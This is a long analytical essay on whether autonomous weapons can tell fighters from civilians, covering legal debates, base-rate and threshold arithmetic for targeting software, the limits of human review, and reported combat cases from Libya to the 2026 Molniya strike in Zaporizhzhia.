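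Wood lists acting as a lookout and directing mortar fire by mobile phone among the activities that can count as direct participation in hostilities but are hard to detect. A weapon that detects only rifles will miss someone doing either. If its designers add phone use as a warning sign, it may flag civilians on the street who are calling home.

A wounded fighter who keeps shooting is still a lawful target, but from above, an unconscious man lying on his stomach beside a rifle may look very much like a man lying down to aim one. Wood argues that the law expects less of attackers who cannot get close. Infantry clearing a trench can hear screams and look at a man before they fire, but the pilot of a fast jet cannot. A court should judge each by the information reasonably available at the time, a principle that comes from a war crimes trial after the Second World War. Wood describes the standard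 fairly for a pilot already in the air, but it does not excuse every weapon with a poor sensor. Article 57 also covers the choice of weapon, so a commander who could have sent a patrol may have to explain why he sent the drone.

Software has its best chance with surrender, because the person is trying to be understood. Wood cites claims that some South Korean sentry systems can demand surrender aloud and recognise several signs of it. In an image taken from directly overhead at 100 metres, though, each raised hand is a spot about three pixels wide next to the fighter's head. The fighter also has to know that the drone is there. If he first hears it two seconds before impact, he has hardly any time to drop his rifle.

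### What better recognition can and cannot fix

With a sharper image, the software could identify the plumber's pipe as a pipe, detect the surrendering man's hands, and perhaps determine whether the wounded man is reaching for his rifle. The extra detail would not help the shopkeeper, whose rifle the software has already recognised.

Suppose ten men with rifles are standing in doorways. Six belong to the armed group and are waiting for orders, and four are guarding their shops. If all ten look alike, software that has only the image must give them all the same label, so it will either mark four civilians as fighters or miss six fighters, even if it never mistakes anything else for a rifle. To tell the men apart, it needs other information, such as hours of observation, an intercepted call or a neighbour who knows them. That information can also be wrong or out of date, like the file on the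 dentist's rooms in the first section.

Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban*, a law article sympathetic to autonomous weapons, break distinction down into separate tasks. One of their examples is a real incident in Afghanistan, in which American soldiers fired on a group of women cutting grass with sickles. They killed one and injured four. To avoid this, an attacker would have had to:

- recognise their clothes as civilian;
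- avoid mistaking anything they wore for a fighter's emblem;
- see that they were cutting grass and not digging positions;
- see that the sickles were not rifles.

Better vision would help with all four. But the soldiers had also inferred hostile intent from earlier attacks in the area, so a clearer view of the sickles might not have removed their suspicion. Trabucco and Heller reply that a machine would not have the soldiers' expectation of finding an enemy. That would not hold if its designers had built in the same expectation, for example by making it apply the "fighter" label more readily where there have been attacks.

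They also cite PatScan, a security system for doorways and turnstiles that can reportedly identify the type of weapon a person is carrying, even if it is concealed, with nearly 95% accuracy. If a drone could do the same from the air, it would usually show that the plumber was unarmed. It would also detect the shopkeeper's rifle and any pistols under other residents' coats, but these weapons wouldn't show that their owners were fighters. Even Marco Sassòli, a legal scholar whom Trabucco and Heller count among the optimists, wrote that it may be particularly difficult to automate the indicators that convince a person that someone is a fighter or is taking a direct part in hostilities.

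### DARPA's attempt to detect intent

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, worked on this harder problem in a programme called URSA. The programme's web page, *Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy*, gives the aim as telling hostile people from innocent ones in a city before American troops come into contact with them. Humans would still make the final decision on whether to escalate, so URSA was closer to decision support than to an autonomous weapon.

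According to Route Fifty's *Surveillance that spots suspicious behavior* (2018), URSA was supposed to measure how people responded to "natural or created stimuli" to help work out what they intended. A machine might approach somebody or give a warning, and software would then analyse what the person did.

Warning a person and watching the response could produce information that a picture does not contain. If a man walking towards a base turns back when a drone warns him, he was probably lost. People who do not turn back are harder to interpret. One may be deaf or may not understand the language, and a frightened teenager may run. A trained attacker may stop, wave and try again an hour later. Testers would have to try the system on many people whose intentions they knew. These would probably be actors, who know that nobody is going to shoot them and may not behave like residents of a city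 at war.

DARPA hired four companies for the first phase: Draper Laboratory, Scientific Systems, SRI International and Soar Technology (Williams, *Can battlefield drones spot threats to troops?*, 2019). It also brought in ethics advisers from the start. Lieutenant Colonel Philip Root, who managed the programme, told Defense One that this approach was new and had proved essential (*Here's the Key Innovation in DARPA AI Project*, 2019).

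Very little is public about how well URSA worked. DARPA's page gives no results, and no detection rate or false alarm rate seems to be public, so nobody outside the programme can say how often it mistook an innocent person for a hostile one. Bennett, a colonel who commanded a US military police brigade, wrote that military police leaders had watched a demonstration, were "highly impressed with the capabilities and potential", and were still discussing with DARPA whether to include URSA in a training exercise.

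The Sociable, a technology news site, quotes DARPA as saying that human inference, despite bias and imperfect memory, "remains our most reliable method" for telling who may be a threat. DARPA (2024) announced in December that it had awarded seven contracts, under a programme called ASIMOV, to develop benchmarks for how ready autonomous systems are for ethically difficult missions. At that point, then, the agency was still paying for research into how to measure this readiness.

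### The dispute over distinction

The ICRC wants states to rule out autonomous weapons that target people. In a position paper quoted by Trabucco and Heller, it argues that protecting civilians and fighters who are out of the fight depends on hard judgements about conduct, intent and causality in each attack, which it calls "legal assessments by humans". In the street, the rifleman's status can depend on his conduct and the shopkeeper's on his intent. The lookout's depends on causality, because he is a target only if his call contributes directly enough to an attack.

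Trabucco and Heller find two assumptions in this argument: that machines will never be able to comply with the law, and that soldiers reliably do. They think both are empirical questions that nobody has properly studied, and they expect machines to eventually outperform soldiers in at least some situations.

But the words "by humans" can also mean that the law requires a person to make the assessment, however accurate the machine is. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found that states and experts may differ on this point. Some think the law concerns only effects, so armed forces may use any combination of people and machines that produces lawful results. Others believe it also requires human evaluation and judgement. They concluded that the law gives no general answer on how much human involvement it requires. A trial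 in which a machine mislabelled fewer civilians than soldiers did would therefore answer only part of the ICRC's objection.

Wood replies that the critics misread the principle of distinction, which governs attacks and not weapons. A bomb cannot distinguish a soldier from a secretary either, and the law leaves the choice of a lawful target to the people who drop it. If an anti-tank weapon might mistake a bulldozer for a tank, its user has to consider whether there are bulldozers in the area. In his view, a weapon's limitations restrict where and how a commander may use it, but do not make it unlawful everywhere. He adds that most current autonomous weapons attack objects such as tanks, ships and missiles, for which distinction is largely a matter of object recognition.

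He also thinks critics ask too much when they want machines to work out what a surrendering soldier is thinking. Article 41 protects a person who *clearly expresses* the intention to surrender, and a machine can recognise raised hands or a white flag. He accepts that a weapon certain to kill every enemy fighter would break the rule against fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. Arguably, then, either autonomous weapons must be able to recognise people who are out of the fight, or users must limit the weapons, for instance to a single strike.

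Wood's main example is an enemy command centre in a city. Between five and ten civilians usually work inside, and he assumes the target is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. A precision bomb would kill everyone in the building. An armed drone would kill the soldiers and probably three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Wood concludes that the attacker would be legally required to use the drone, because the bomb would be lawful and the drone would kill fewer civilians.

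### Whether the reply works in a mixed street

The example depends on the building, because the command centre is a military objective and the attacker can say that he directed the drone at it and that the janitor's death was incidental. In a street full of people, which is not itself a military objective, each person the drone shoots is a separate target. If one of them is the plumber, his death is not incidental to an attack on any lawful target. Article 51 lists, as an example of an indiscriminate attack, a bombardment that treats several separate military objectives in a city as one. It would be odd if a user could make the plumber's death incidental by declaring the whole street to be the target.

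The comparison with a bomb is also a much weaker argument for using an autonomous drone here, because an attacker could rarely justify bombing a busy street to kill one rifleman. The realistic alternatives are sending a patrol, using a drone whose operator approves each target, or waiting. The duty to choose the least harmful feasible means may well favour one of these.

Wood proposes that where fighters and civilians look alike, the weapon should treat everyone as a civilian until there is conclusive evidence of direct participation. It would check whether a person is armed and whether he is using his weapon in a way that makes him a target, such as by pointing it at friendly troops or at people the law protects. This would work quite well for the six people in the street. The drone could attack the rifleman but would spare the lookout, the wounded man and the surrendering man, as well as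 the shopkeeper if he kept his rifle lowered. The plumber would be safe if the software could tell a pipe from a rifle, or at least did not classify him as aiming it.

The shopkeeper would still meet both of Wood's conditions if he pointed his rifle at a looter, who is also a civilian, even though guarding a shop against thieves is not part of the fighting between the army and the armed group. The software would also have to detect where the rifle is pointing. In the overhead image from 100 metres, the thin line shows the rifle's angle but may not show which end is the muzzle, so the software would have to rely on the man's posture or a closer image.

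Restricting the drone to a particular area does not solve these problems, because civilians are there too. Wood concedes that some systems cannot lawfully operate in some environments, and that it will probably be practically impossible to tell fighters from civilians when no fighting is going on. He adds that human soldiers have the same difficulty. His reply shows that the law does not forbid every autonomous weapon in every city. But a weapon that followed his cautious rule would also ignore the lookout and any fighter who kept his rifle lowered. An army that wanted to attack those people would have to loosen the rule, which would also put the shopkeeper at risk.

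## How small error rates produce many wrongly flagged civilians

The probability that a person marked on the screen is a fighter, called precision, depends heavily on how many fighters are in the street, so a commander cannot judge it from a low false alarm rate alone. All the rates and head counts for the street below are illustrative and do not describe any real weapon.

### From false alarms to precision

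Let p be the share of fighters among the people the camera sees, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. In a crowd of N people, the software flags dpN fighters and f(1 − p)N civilians. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two gives the precision, and N cancels:

precision = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

On a street with 100 people, five of them fighters, software with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate would flag on average 4.5 fighters and 4.75 of the 95 civilians. Its precision, the share of flagged people who are fighters, would be 4.5/9.25, or about 49%, so a weapon that attacked everyone flagged would attack slightly more civilians than fighters. If only one of the 100 people were a fighter, precision would fall to about 15%.

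| Fighters among 100 people | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Precision | False alarm rate needed for 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 2.5 | 95% | 10% |
| 20 | 18 | 4 | 82% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 4.75 | 49% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 4.95 | 15% | 0.1% |

The software's error rates are the same in every row. A manufacturer who tests it on 50 actors playing fighters and 50 playing civilians can honestly report 95% precision, but precision may fall to 15% when the buyer uses it in a market. Any accuracy figure given without the mix of fighters and civilians behind it can mislead in the same way, including the one reported for Lavender, Israeli target-listing software that a later section covers.

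Lowering the false alarm rate helps more than raising the detection rate. Finding all five fighters would raise precision only from 49% to 51%, whereas halving the false alarm rate would raise it to 65%. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) describes the same difficulty in software that looks for intruders on computer networks. Erbacher, of the US Army Research Laboratory, complains that people in the field still don't clearly understand how low a "low" false alarm rate has to be, more than twenty years after another researcher warned them about it.

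American Patriot air defence batteries in Iraq in 2003 faced a very low share of enemy targets. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, there were nine ballistic missile attacks that the batteries might have been expected to counter in the first 30 days, and 41,000 aircraft sorties. A battery that saw every sortie and mistook just one in a thousand for a missile would have raised 41 false alarms against nine real attacks. Patriots did shoot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18. Investigations found several causes, including poor communications and a failed identification signal, but the crews had also prepared for far more missile attacks than occurred.

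### What a stricter threshold costs

The trade-off between false alarms and missed fighters can be calculated by assuming that fighters' and civilians' scores follow bell curves of the same width, with the fighters' curve centred on a higher score. The example's rates of 90% and 5% then determine every other pair of rates the software can reach. The street again holds five fighters and 95 civilians.

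| False alarm rate | Detection rate | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Precision | Chance that a person exactly at the threshold is a fighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 97% | 4.9 | 14.3 | 25% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 90% | 4.5 | 4.75 | 49% | 8% |
| 0.5% | 64% | 3.2 | 0.48 | 87% | 58% |
| 0.1% | 43% | 2.2 | 0.1 | 96% | 86% |

The first step down the table prevents more than nine civilians from being wrongly flagged and misses about a third of an additional fighter, while the last step prevents only 0.4 of a wrongly flagged civilian and misses a whole additional fighter. To reach 90% precision by moving the threshold alone, the user would have to miss about two in five fighters. Keeping the 90% detection rate while cutting false alarms to 0.5% would take better software or a better picture.

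The last column is the one to compare with any rule about doubt, because precision is an average over everyone flagged, including people with very high scores. Someone who has only just passed the threshold is much less likely to be a fighter. At the 5% setting, about half of the flagged people are fighters, but a person at the threshold has only an 8% chance of being one.

### How probable is probable enough

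Let C be the cost of killing a civilian and M the cost of missing a fighter, and let q be the probability that a particular person is a fighter. Firing has an expected cost of (1 − q)C, because the harm arises only if he is a civilian. Holding fire has an expected cost of qM. Firing is the cheaper choice when (1 − q)C < qM, which rearranges to

q > C / (C + M)

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives a general rule, which it credits to Elkan, for how confident a classifier must be before acting. If killing a civilian and missing a fighter are equally bad, a weapon following this rule may fire when the target is more than 50% likely to be a fighter. If killing a civilian is nine times as bad, the likelihood must be above 90%, and if it is 99 times as bad, above 99%.

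The rule can also be used in reverse, to calculate how much worse one error is than the other under a given threshold. In a medical example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, a man who would accept a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20% considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. Similarly, firing at everyone flagged at the 5% setting implies that missing a fighter is about 11 times as bad as killing a civilian. The engineer who chose the setting may never have made that comparison. If he required at least a 90% chance that each person flagged was a fighter, the weapon would flag only 38% of the fighters.

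*To do or not to do* (2021) points out that the cost rule requires calibrated probabilities, not raw confidence scores. Even a score calibrated on a balanced test set would be far too high in the market, where far fewer than half the people are combatants.

Some military lawyers reason similarly. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) argue that an attacker may accept more doubt about a more valuable target. They multiply the value of the desired effect by the chance of achieving it, and compare the result with the harm of a mistaken attack multiplied by its probability. When the target is a person, the chance that the weapon kills him is normally the same whether he is a fighter or a civilian, so it cancels out and leaves the cost rule. The value has to be discounted if his death would achieve little, for instance because an armed group would quickly replace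 its leader.

Schmitt and Schauss insist that nobody should apply their formula mechanically, because its values can't be quantified exactly. They also find that the law sets no fixed level of certainty. Britain's manual gives a person the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is "substantial". American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan needed "reasonable certainty", and a 2013 US policy for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields required "near certainty". Soldiers can work with such phrases, but someone has to translate them into a number for an autonomous weapon.

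Under the cost rule, if failing to attack a fighter would be four times as bad as killing a civilian, the required probability that the target is a fighter drops to 20%, so the weapon may fire at someone who is probably a civilian. In *Killing in the Fog of War*, Haque (2012) considers this a fatal defect of any rule that only weighs the two errors against each other. He would forbid soldiers to attack anyone they do not reasonably believe to be a combatant, whatever the stakes. Above that minimum, the required certainty would depend on how bad each error would be, counting killing as morally worse than letting die. For a targeted killing of someone who poses no immediate threat, he would almost always demand conclusive reason.

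*Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) replies that the floor should be a preponderance of the evidence, so that the person is more likely than not a combatant. It rejects the extra weight Haque adds above the floor, arguing that this counts the same consideration twice. Schmitt and Schauss object that Haque brings ideas from outside the law into it, though they too accept that speculation alone cannot justify an attack. Haque's position is more persuasive where a machine does the firing, because a badly chosen setting repeats its error with every person who passes the camera, while a commander who weighs the considerations badly errs once. Even the more lenient floor of 50% would rule out the 5% setting in the example, and the 0.5% setting would pass only narrowly.

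### Adding a reviewer

Suppose a human reviewer checks the 4.5 fighters and 4.75 civilians whom the software has flagged, and approves all the fighters. If he catches half of the wrong flags, about 2.4 civilians remain and precision rises from 49% to 65%. If he catches 90%, about 0.48 civilians remain and precision reaches 90%. In the street with one fighter, the same catch rates would raise precision from 15% to 27% and 65% respectively. These catch rates are assumptions, and a later section covers the rates measured in experiments.

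A reviewer this good would remove as many false alarms as cutting the software's false alarm rate tenfold. The reviewer may also reject some real fighters. Rejecting one in ten of those the software flagged would lower the overall detection rate from 90% to 81%, but precision would hardly change.

A reviewer who mistakes 10% of ordinary civilians for fighters in testing may catch fewer than nine tenths of the software's wrong flags. The software flagged those civilians because something in the picture resembled a rifle, and the reviewer is looking at the same picture. If the plumber's wrench is a dark line one pixel thick, the picture lacks the detail that the software or the reviewer would need to tell it from a rifle.

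Statisticians handle this with a covariance term, as in *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease in sheep. If the software wrongly flags a share f of civilians and the reviewer on his own would wrongly flag a share r, the share whom both get wrong is

fr + ρ√(f(1 − f) × r(1 − r))

where ρ is the correlation between their mistakes on civilians. With f at 5% and r at 10%, the street with five fighters gives these results:

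| Correlation of mistakes | Wrong flags the reviewer catches | Civilians approved for attack | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.48 | 90% |
| 0.25 | 57% | 2.0 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 3.6 | 56% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in all three rows and would score the same in a test without the software. Testing the reviewer and the software separately therefore cannot show how well they work together.

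A second check catches fewer errors if it tends to repeat the mistakes of the first, as happens with some medical tests. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, used records of patients who had taken the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test was positive for 129 of the 1,299 patients without cancer, so it correctly cleared about 90% of them. If the second test's errors had been independent of the first's, it should have cleared about 116 of those 129 patients, but it cleared only 66. The correlation between the two tests was 0.479. This comparison probably understates how many errors human review would catch, because a human reviewer differs from the software more than a test differs from its own repeat.

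### Whether people and software make the same mistakes

Researchers have compared people and image-recognition networks using a measure called error consistency. It is 0 if two observers misclassify the same images only as often as expected by chance, and 1 if they always misclassify the same images. For distorted images, *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2022) reports averages of 0.127 between networks and people and 0.361 between people of different age groups. *Seeing eye-to-eye?* (2020) found no compelling correlation between the errors of people and networks under most kinds of image distortion, though some of its comparisons rested on few errors.

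Networks make mistakes much more like one another's than like people's. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) reported an error consistency as high as 0.793 between two networks, and *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) also found that machines tend to share mistakes with other machines rather than with people.

This is evidence for human review, because a person is likely to catch more of a network's mistakes than a second network of equal accuracy and similar design. But that advantage may be shrinking. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) found that Imagen, an image-generating model used as a classifier, made the most human-like errors yet, though its errors still matched people's much less than people's errors matched each other's. A second human reviewer may also add less than expected, because in the 2022 study people's errors became more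 alike as the images got noisier.

Participants in these experiments did general image-recognition tasks and did not check a machine's labels. A weapon's reviewer sees the label "rifle" before he has looked at the image properly, which could increase the correlation between his errors and the software's. The software and the reviewer will also both correctly identify the armed shopkeeper's rifle, which does not show whether he is a combatant.

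How much the reviewer helps therefore depends on what information he has that the software did not. *Bayesian updating and sequential testing* similarly recommends that doctors use a different kind of test rather than repeat the first one, because they gain more from it. In urban fighting, the reviewer could use a second camera angle or a neighbour's account.

### More frames of the same scene

A camera that takes thirty frames a second seems to give the software many chances to check a label. If the software had to label someone a fighter in three consecutive frames, and its errors were independent, the false alarm rate would fall from 5% to 0.05³, or about 0.01%. Almost no civilians would be wrongly flagged, but the detection rate would also fall, to 73%.

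But three consecutive frames span less than a tenth of a second. The plumber moves about 9 centimetres in that time, and his wrench looks the same. If a wrong label in one frame has a 95% chance of recurring in the next, the three-frame rule lowers the false alarm rate only to 0.05 × 0.95², or 4.5%, and flags 4.3 civilians instead of 4.75. Requiring several frames does cut stray detections, as Venkat and Anjali found. Frames taken ten seconds apart, or from the other side of the street, would give much stronger evidence, provided the tracker is still following the same man.

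A badly chosen rule can increase the number of civilians wrongly flagged. If the weapon flags anyone who passes the threshold in *any* frame, and its mistakes are independent, it would flag 79% of the civilians within one second. If its mistakes are correlated, the number grows more slowly because the same people keep triggering the alarm. In the bowel cancer data, counting a patient as positive if either test was positive raised the number of false positives from 129 to 177.

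### What the example leaves out

Nobody has published the share of fighters among the people a weapon's camera records in a city. A single figure would not be enough, because the share differs between a market and a barricade, and between morning and afternoon.

Precision also changes when shooting starts. If 60 of the 95 civilians run indoors and all five fighters stay outside, precision rises from 49% to 72% with no improvement in the software. But the civilians still outside may be crouching, running or dragging someone away, and if that doubles their false alarm rate, precision drops to 56%. Fighters will also take cover, which lowers the detection rate.

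Prior intelligence can matter even more, because an army normally uses it to decide where to send a weapon. If informants and intercepted calls point to a building where half of the people are fighters, the top row of the first table applies and precision is 95%, so the 15% figure is not typical of all attacks. But the higher precision depends on accurate intelligence. Just Security describes an investigation by the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal, which found that one in five of more than 100 coalition airstrikes in northern Iraq in 2016 and 2017 had killed civilians. Some of the dead had been near a legitimate target, but many others appeared to be victims of flawed or outdated intelligence. If the intelligence on a building is old and the armed group has left, p is zero, and everyone the software flags there is a civilian.

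## What is known of autonomous weapons in combat

Public reports describe only a few cases in which a weapon other than a mine or air defence system may have selected its own target and killed someone. The best known involve a Turkish drone in Libya, a Ukrainian test near Bakhmut, and two Russian drones, the V2U and the Molniya. Much of the evidence comes from the weapons' makers or from one side in a war, so some entries in the table are tentative.

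| Case | What it was set to attack | Who could have stopped it | Who was hurt | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | Unclear; the reported targets were convoys and retreating soldiers | Nobody, if it flew without a data link | Unknown | None shown |
| Ten quadcopters near Bakhmut, 2024 | Everything in a chosen area | Nobody after launch | About two soldiers, according to a drone maker | None shown |
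| V2U, Ukraine, since 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | No reported deaths from attacks in which it chose the target | None shown |
| Molniya, Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026 | Objects at a petrol station, probably propane tanks | Nobody after launch | Three civilians killed | Closest to harm to a bystander |

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small quadcopter from the Turkish company STM that flies at a target and detonates an explosive charge near it. In March 2020, forces loyal to Libya's UN-backed government began an offensive out of Tripoli against the troops of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. Nearly everything written about the drone's role in the offensive is based on two paragraphs in the UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021).

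The panel wrote that remotely piloted combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" convoys and retreating soldiers. It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. Some news outlets, including Live Science in *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya*, concluded that a machine might have killed people on its own for the first time.

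The panel's wording supports a weaker claim. Because of the "or", a reader cannot tell whether a Kargu-2 or an ordinary piloted drone carried out any particular attack. A weapon that can attack without a data link may also attack while an operator steers it over one. The two paragraphs give no date, place or death toll for any Kargu-2 strike. The panel's main job was to trace breaches of an arms embargo, and it listed the Kargu-2 among the weapons Turkey had sent to Libya in breach of it. It based its account of the fighting on confidential military sources, UN reporting, think-tank analyses and social media. Live Science mentions that remnants of a Kargu-2 turned up in Libya, but wreckage does not show how anyone had used the drone.

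Readers have also misunderstood what the panel wrote about casualties. In its second paragraph, the panel wrote "These suffered significant casualties", referring to Haftar's Pantsir S-1 air defence systems. An article from The Verge, which Rešlová reprints as part of a teaching case in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, applies the sentence to Haftar's forces in general. Crew members may well have died with their Pantsirs, but the panel gave no number and attributed the losses to piloted drones and autonomous weapons together.

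The same article is otherwise cautious and notes that the panel never said outright that unsupervised machines had killed people. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drone warfare, told The Verge that the text "heavily implies" that the attack involved machine learning. Jack McDonald of King's College London was more sceptical. He accepted that someone could use a Kargu-2 autonomously but said nobody knew whether anyone had. He also pointed out that the same fighting involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which makes it harder to attribute any death to one weapon.

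According to the ICRC's *Loitering munitions legal rules for autonomy in weapon systems* (2023), STM advertised the drone as having "both autonomous and manual modes" before the UN report, but afterwards said that the operator fully performed its missions. Neither statement settles what happened in Libya, because a manufacturer has a commercial reason to exaggerate a drone's autonomy to buyers and a legal reason to deny it to the UN.

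Nothing published about these attacks identifies a victim, so there is no evidence that anyone was misidentified. The risk was real, though, because some retreating soldiers will be wounded or trying to surrender. In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), the legal scholar Hitoshi Nasu suggests that software might recognise a dropped weapon as a sign of surrender, but notes that some people cannot get rid of their weapons. He also doubts that image processing can detect unconsciousness or internal injuries. Attacking a person in either condition would be an error of wrong status.

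Nasu proposes that commanders send the drone only where they expect no civilians, which in a city would usually mean not using it.

### The test near Bakhmut

In June 2026 a Ukrainian drone maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, told New Scientist that autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers in a test two years earlier. In his account, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), ten quadcopters flew to the front in "Terminator mode", with no data link or video feed. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. Pilots later sent other drones to inspect the area and concluded that the quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) dates the test to about mid-2024 and places it near Chasiv Yar, a heavily contested town west of Bakhmut.

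The account comes only from Kokhanovskyy, who had a commercial motive to make the drones sound effective, and Ukraine's government has not confirmed it. But he was admitting to something that Ukrainian policy forbids, at a press event hosted by a Ukrainian embassy. Tom's Hardware reports that other officials there said the government was discussing with defence companies whether to relax the ban. A sentence in a later Tom's Hardware article, *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, could mean that Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, also confirmed the killings, but it may only repeat the earlier story.

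If each drone hit a different target, two soldiers and a truck account for only about three of the ten. The rest may have hit the same truck, crashed, or attacked something that the later flight did not find. That flight also seems to be the only basis for calling the dead men soldiers. A pilot may recognise a uniform through a camera, but nobody has published the footage.

According to Kokhanovskyy, the software did not distinguish soldiers from civilians. The people who chose the area decided in advance that everyone in it was a soldier. If a resident had stayed behind in a cellar and come out for water, the drone could have correctly identified him as a person and killed him. The error would have been about his status, and it would have been made by the people who assumed that only soldiers were left in the area. No report suggests that this happened.

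The deaths of two soldiers also do not prove that the weapon is accurate. If a share *x* of the people such a weapon kills are civilians, and each death is independent of the others, the chance that the first two victims are both soldiers is (1 − *x*)². This chance stays above 5% until *x* reaches about 78%, so even a very inaccurate weapon could have produced the same result. If no civilians were in the area, the test could not show whether the software can tell them from soldiers.

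AvBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that Kokhanovskyy's company has not repeated the trial. One academic who spoke to New Scientist inferred that the test showed drones are more effective with a person in the loop, but the official ban could explain the decision just as well.

### Russia's V2U

Russia has used the V2U, a loitering munition, in combat since February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Ukraine's military intelligence agency took one apart and found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that can run image-recognition software during flight. The agency believes this computer lets the V2U fly and select targets autonomously, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. The software navigates by comparing the camera's view with stored photographs of the terrain, so the drone depends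 less on satellite signals that Ukraine can jam.

The V2U's components are good evidence of what the drone could do, but much weaker evidence of what it does on a typical mission. Ukrainian investigators have found computers from the same family as the V2U's in an upgraded Shahed attack drone and in a cruise missile. A computer of this kind can match terrain, or hold a lock on a target that a pilot has chosen, without choosing a target itself. The V2U also contains an Intel wireless adapter, so the components alone do not show whether an operator could have contacted the drone in flight.

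No public account identifies the objects the V2U's software looks for or describes an attack in which the software chose the target. According to The Insider, Russia had tested drones that select their own targets before July 2026, but nobody had reported any deaths from those attacks. A V2U may still have killed people this way without anyone noticing, since the police and the families would have seen a drone strike but not how the target was chosen.

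Ukraine has run similar tests. Fedorov told The New York Times that Ukraine had tried a fully autonomous system against fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea. No deaths have been reported from these tests either.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone that resembles a model aeroplane, exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times published an investigation on 24 August. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a detailed summary of it, Ukrainian officials and drone experts think that an operator programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station and that, as it approached, onboard software was supposed to find the final target, most likely propane tanks, which it had been trained to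 recognise from images.

According to Tom's Hardware, the drone failed to get past an apartment building on the way to its destination, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

The investigators gave several reasons for thinking that no person was flying it:

- The Molniya drones that they examined had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator.
- The drone flew in a group of about six, and none of the six transmitted a radio signal.
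- They found Jetson Orin computers inside, loaded with images of the terrain along the route.
- The Russians had not encrypted the computers, so the experts could read the code and see which types of object the drones would attack.

The missing antennas and the radio silence are strong evidence that nobody could steer the drone or call it off. Drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable also need no radio, but they would normally leave a spool or cable in the wreckage, and the published summaries mention neither.

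There is less evidence that the software had already chosen a target when the drone crashed. The Insider and Tom's Hardware both write that it had, but they may have inferred this from the code and the drone's destination. The code shows what the software could look for, but neither Meduza nor Tom's Hardware mentions a log of what it had detected on this flight. A drone that hits a wall on its approach may still have been navigating by its stored images.

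Almost all the experts and officials who examined the wreckage were Ukrainian, and Ukraine has an interest in publicising Russian attacks on civilians. Some of their findings have outside support. Reporters saw two similar drones that had failed to explode and photographed the computer in each, and Nvidia confirmed the computer model from the photographs. But Meduza points out that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. The public evidence that this drone was autonomous therefore consists partly of its resemblance to others. Ukraine had already found wreckage of the same type, with a camera and a computer but no antenna, before 6 July.

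The model of a drone is not enough to show that it was operating autonomously, because Russia also uses Molniyas with remote pilots. Euromaidan Press' *Russian drone tracked moving car on Kharkiv road and killed man* describes a Molniya that hit a moving car and concludes from the precision of the hit that someone was probably steering it live. That is a reasonable guess, but good tracking software might also follow a car on an open road.

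The drone in Zaporizhzhia probably flew without human control. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, called the incident the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. The three victims died because the drone failed to get past a building. Nothing suggests that its software detected any of them or labelled them as targets, so the case is not evidence that software mistook a civilian for a fighter.

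Harm to a bystander is the closest of the four kinds of error, but it fits poorly because the operator in the example of the sniper and the two children had correctly identified a lawful target, and the petrol station may not have been one. A petrol station is normally a civilian object, and an attacker may target it only if it contributes effectively to military action, for instance by fuelling an army's vehicles, and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. The published accounts do not say what the Russian operators believed about this one. If they wrongly thought it supplied troops, people made an error of status or data before launch. If they knew it served only civilians, they made no mistake about the target. Software that correctly recognised a propane tank would not have corrected either problem.

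Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, asks who intended the three deaths and answers that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". He is right that this makes it harder to hold anyone criminally responsible for the deaths. But people still chose the petrol station and sent an explosive drone they could not stop over a residential area.

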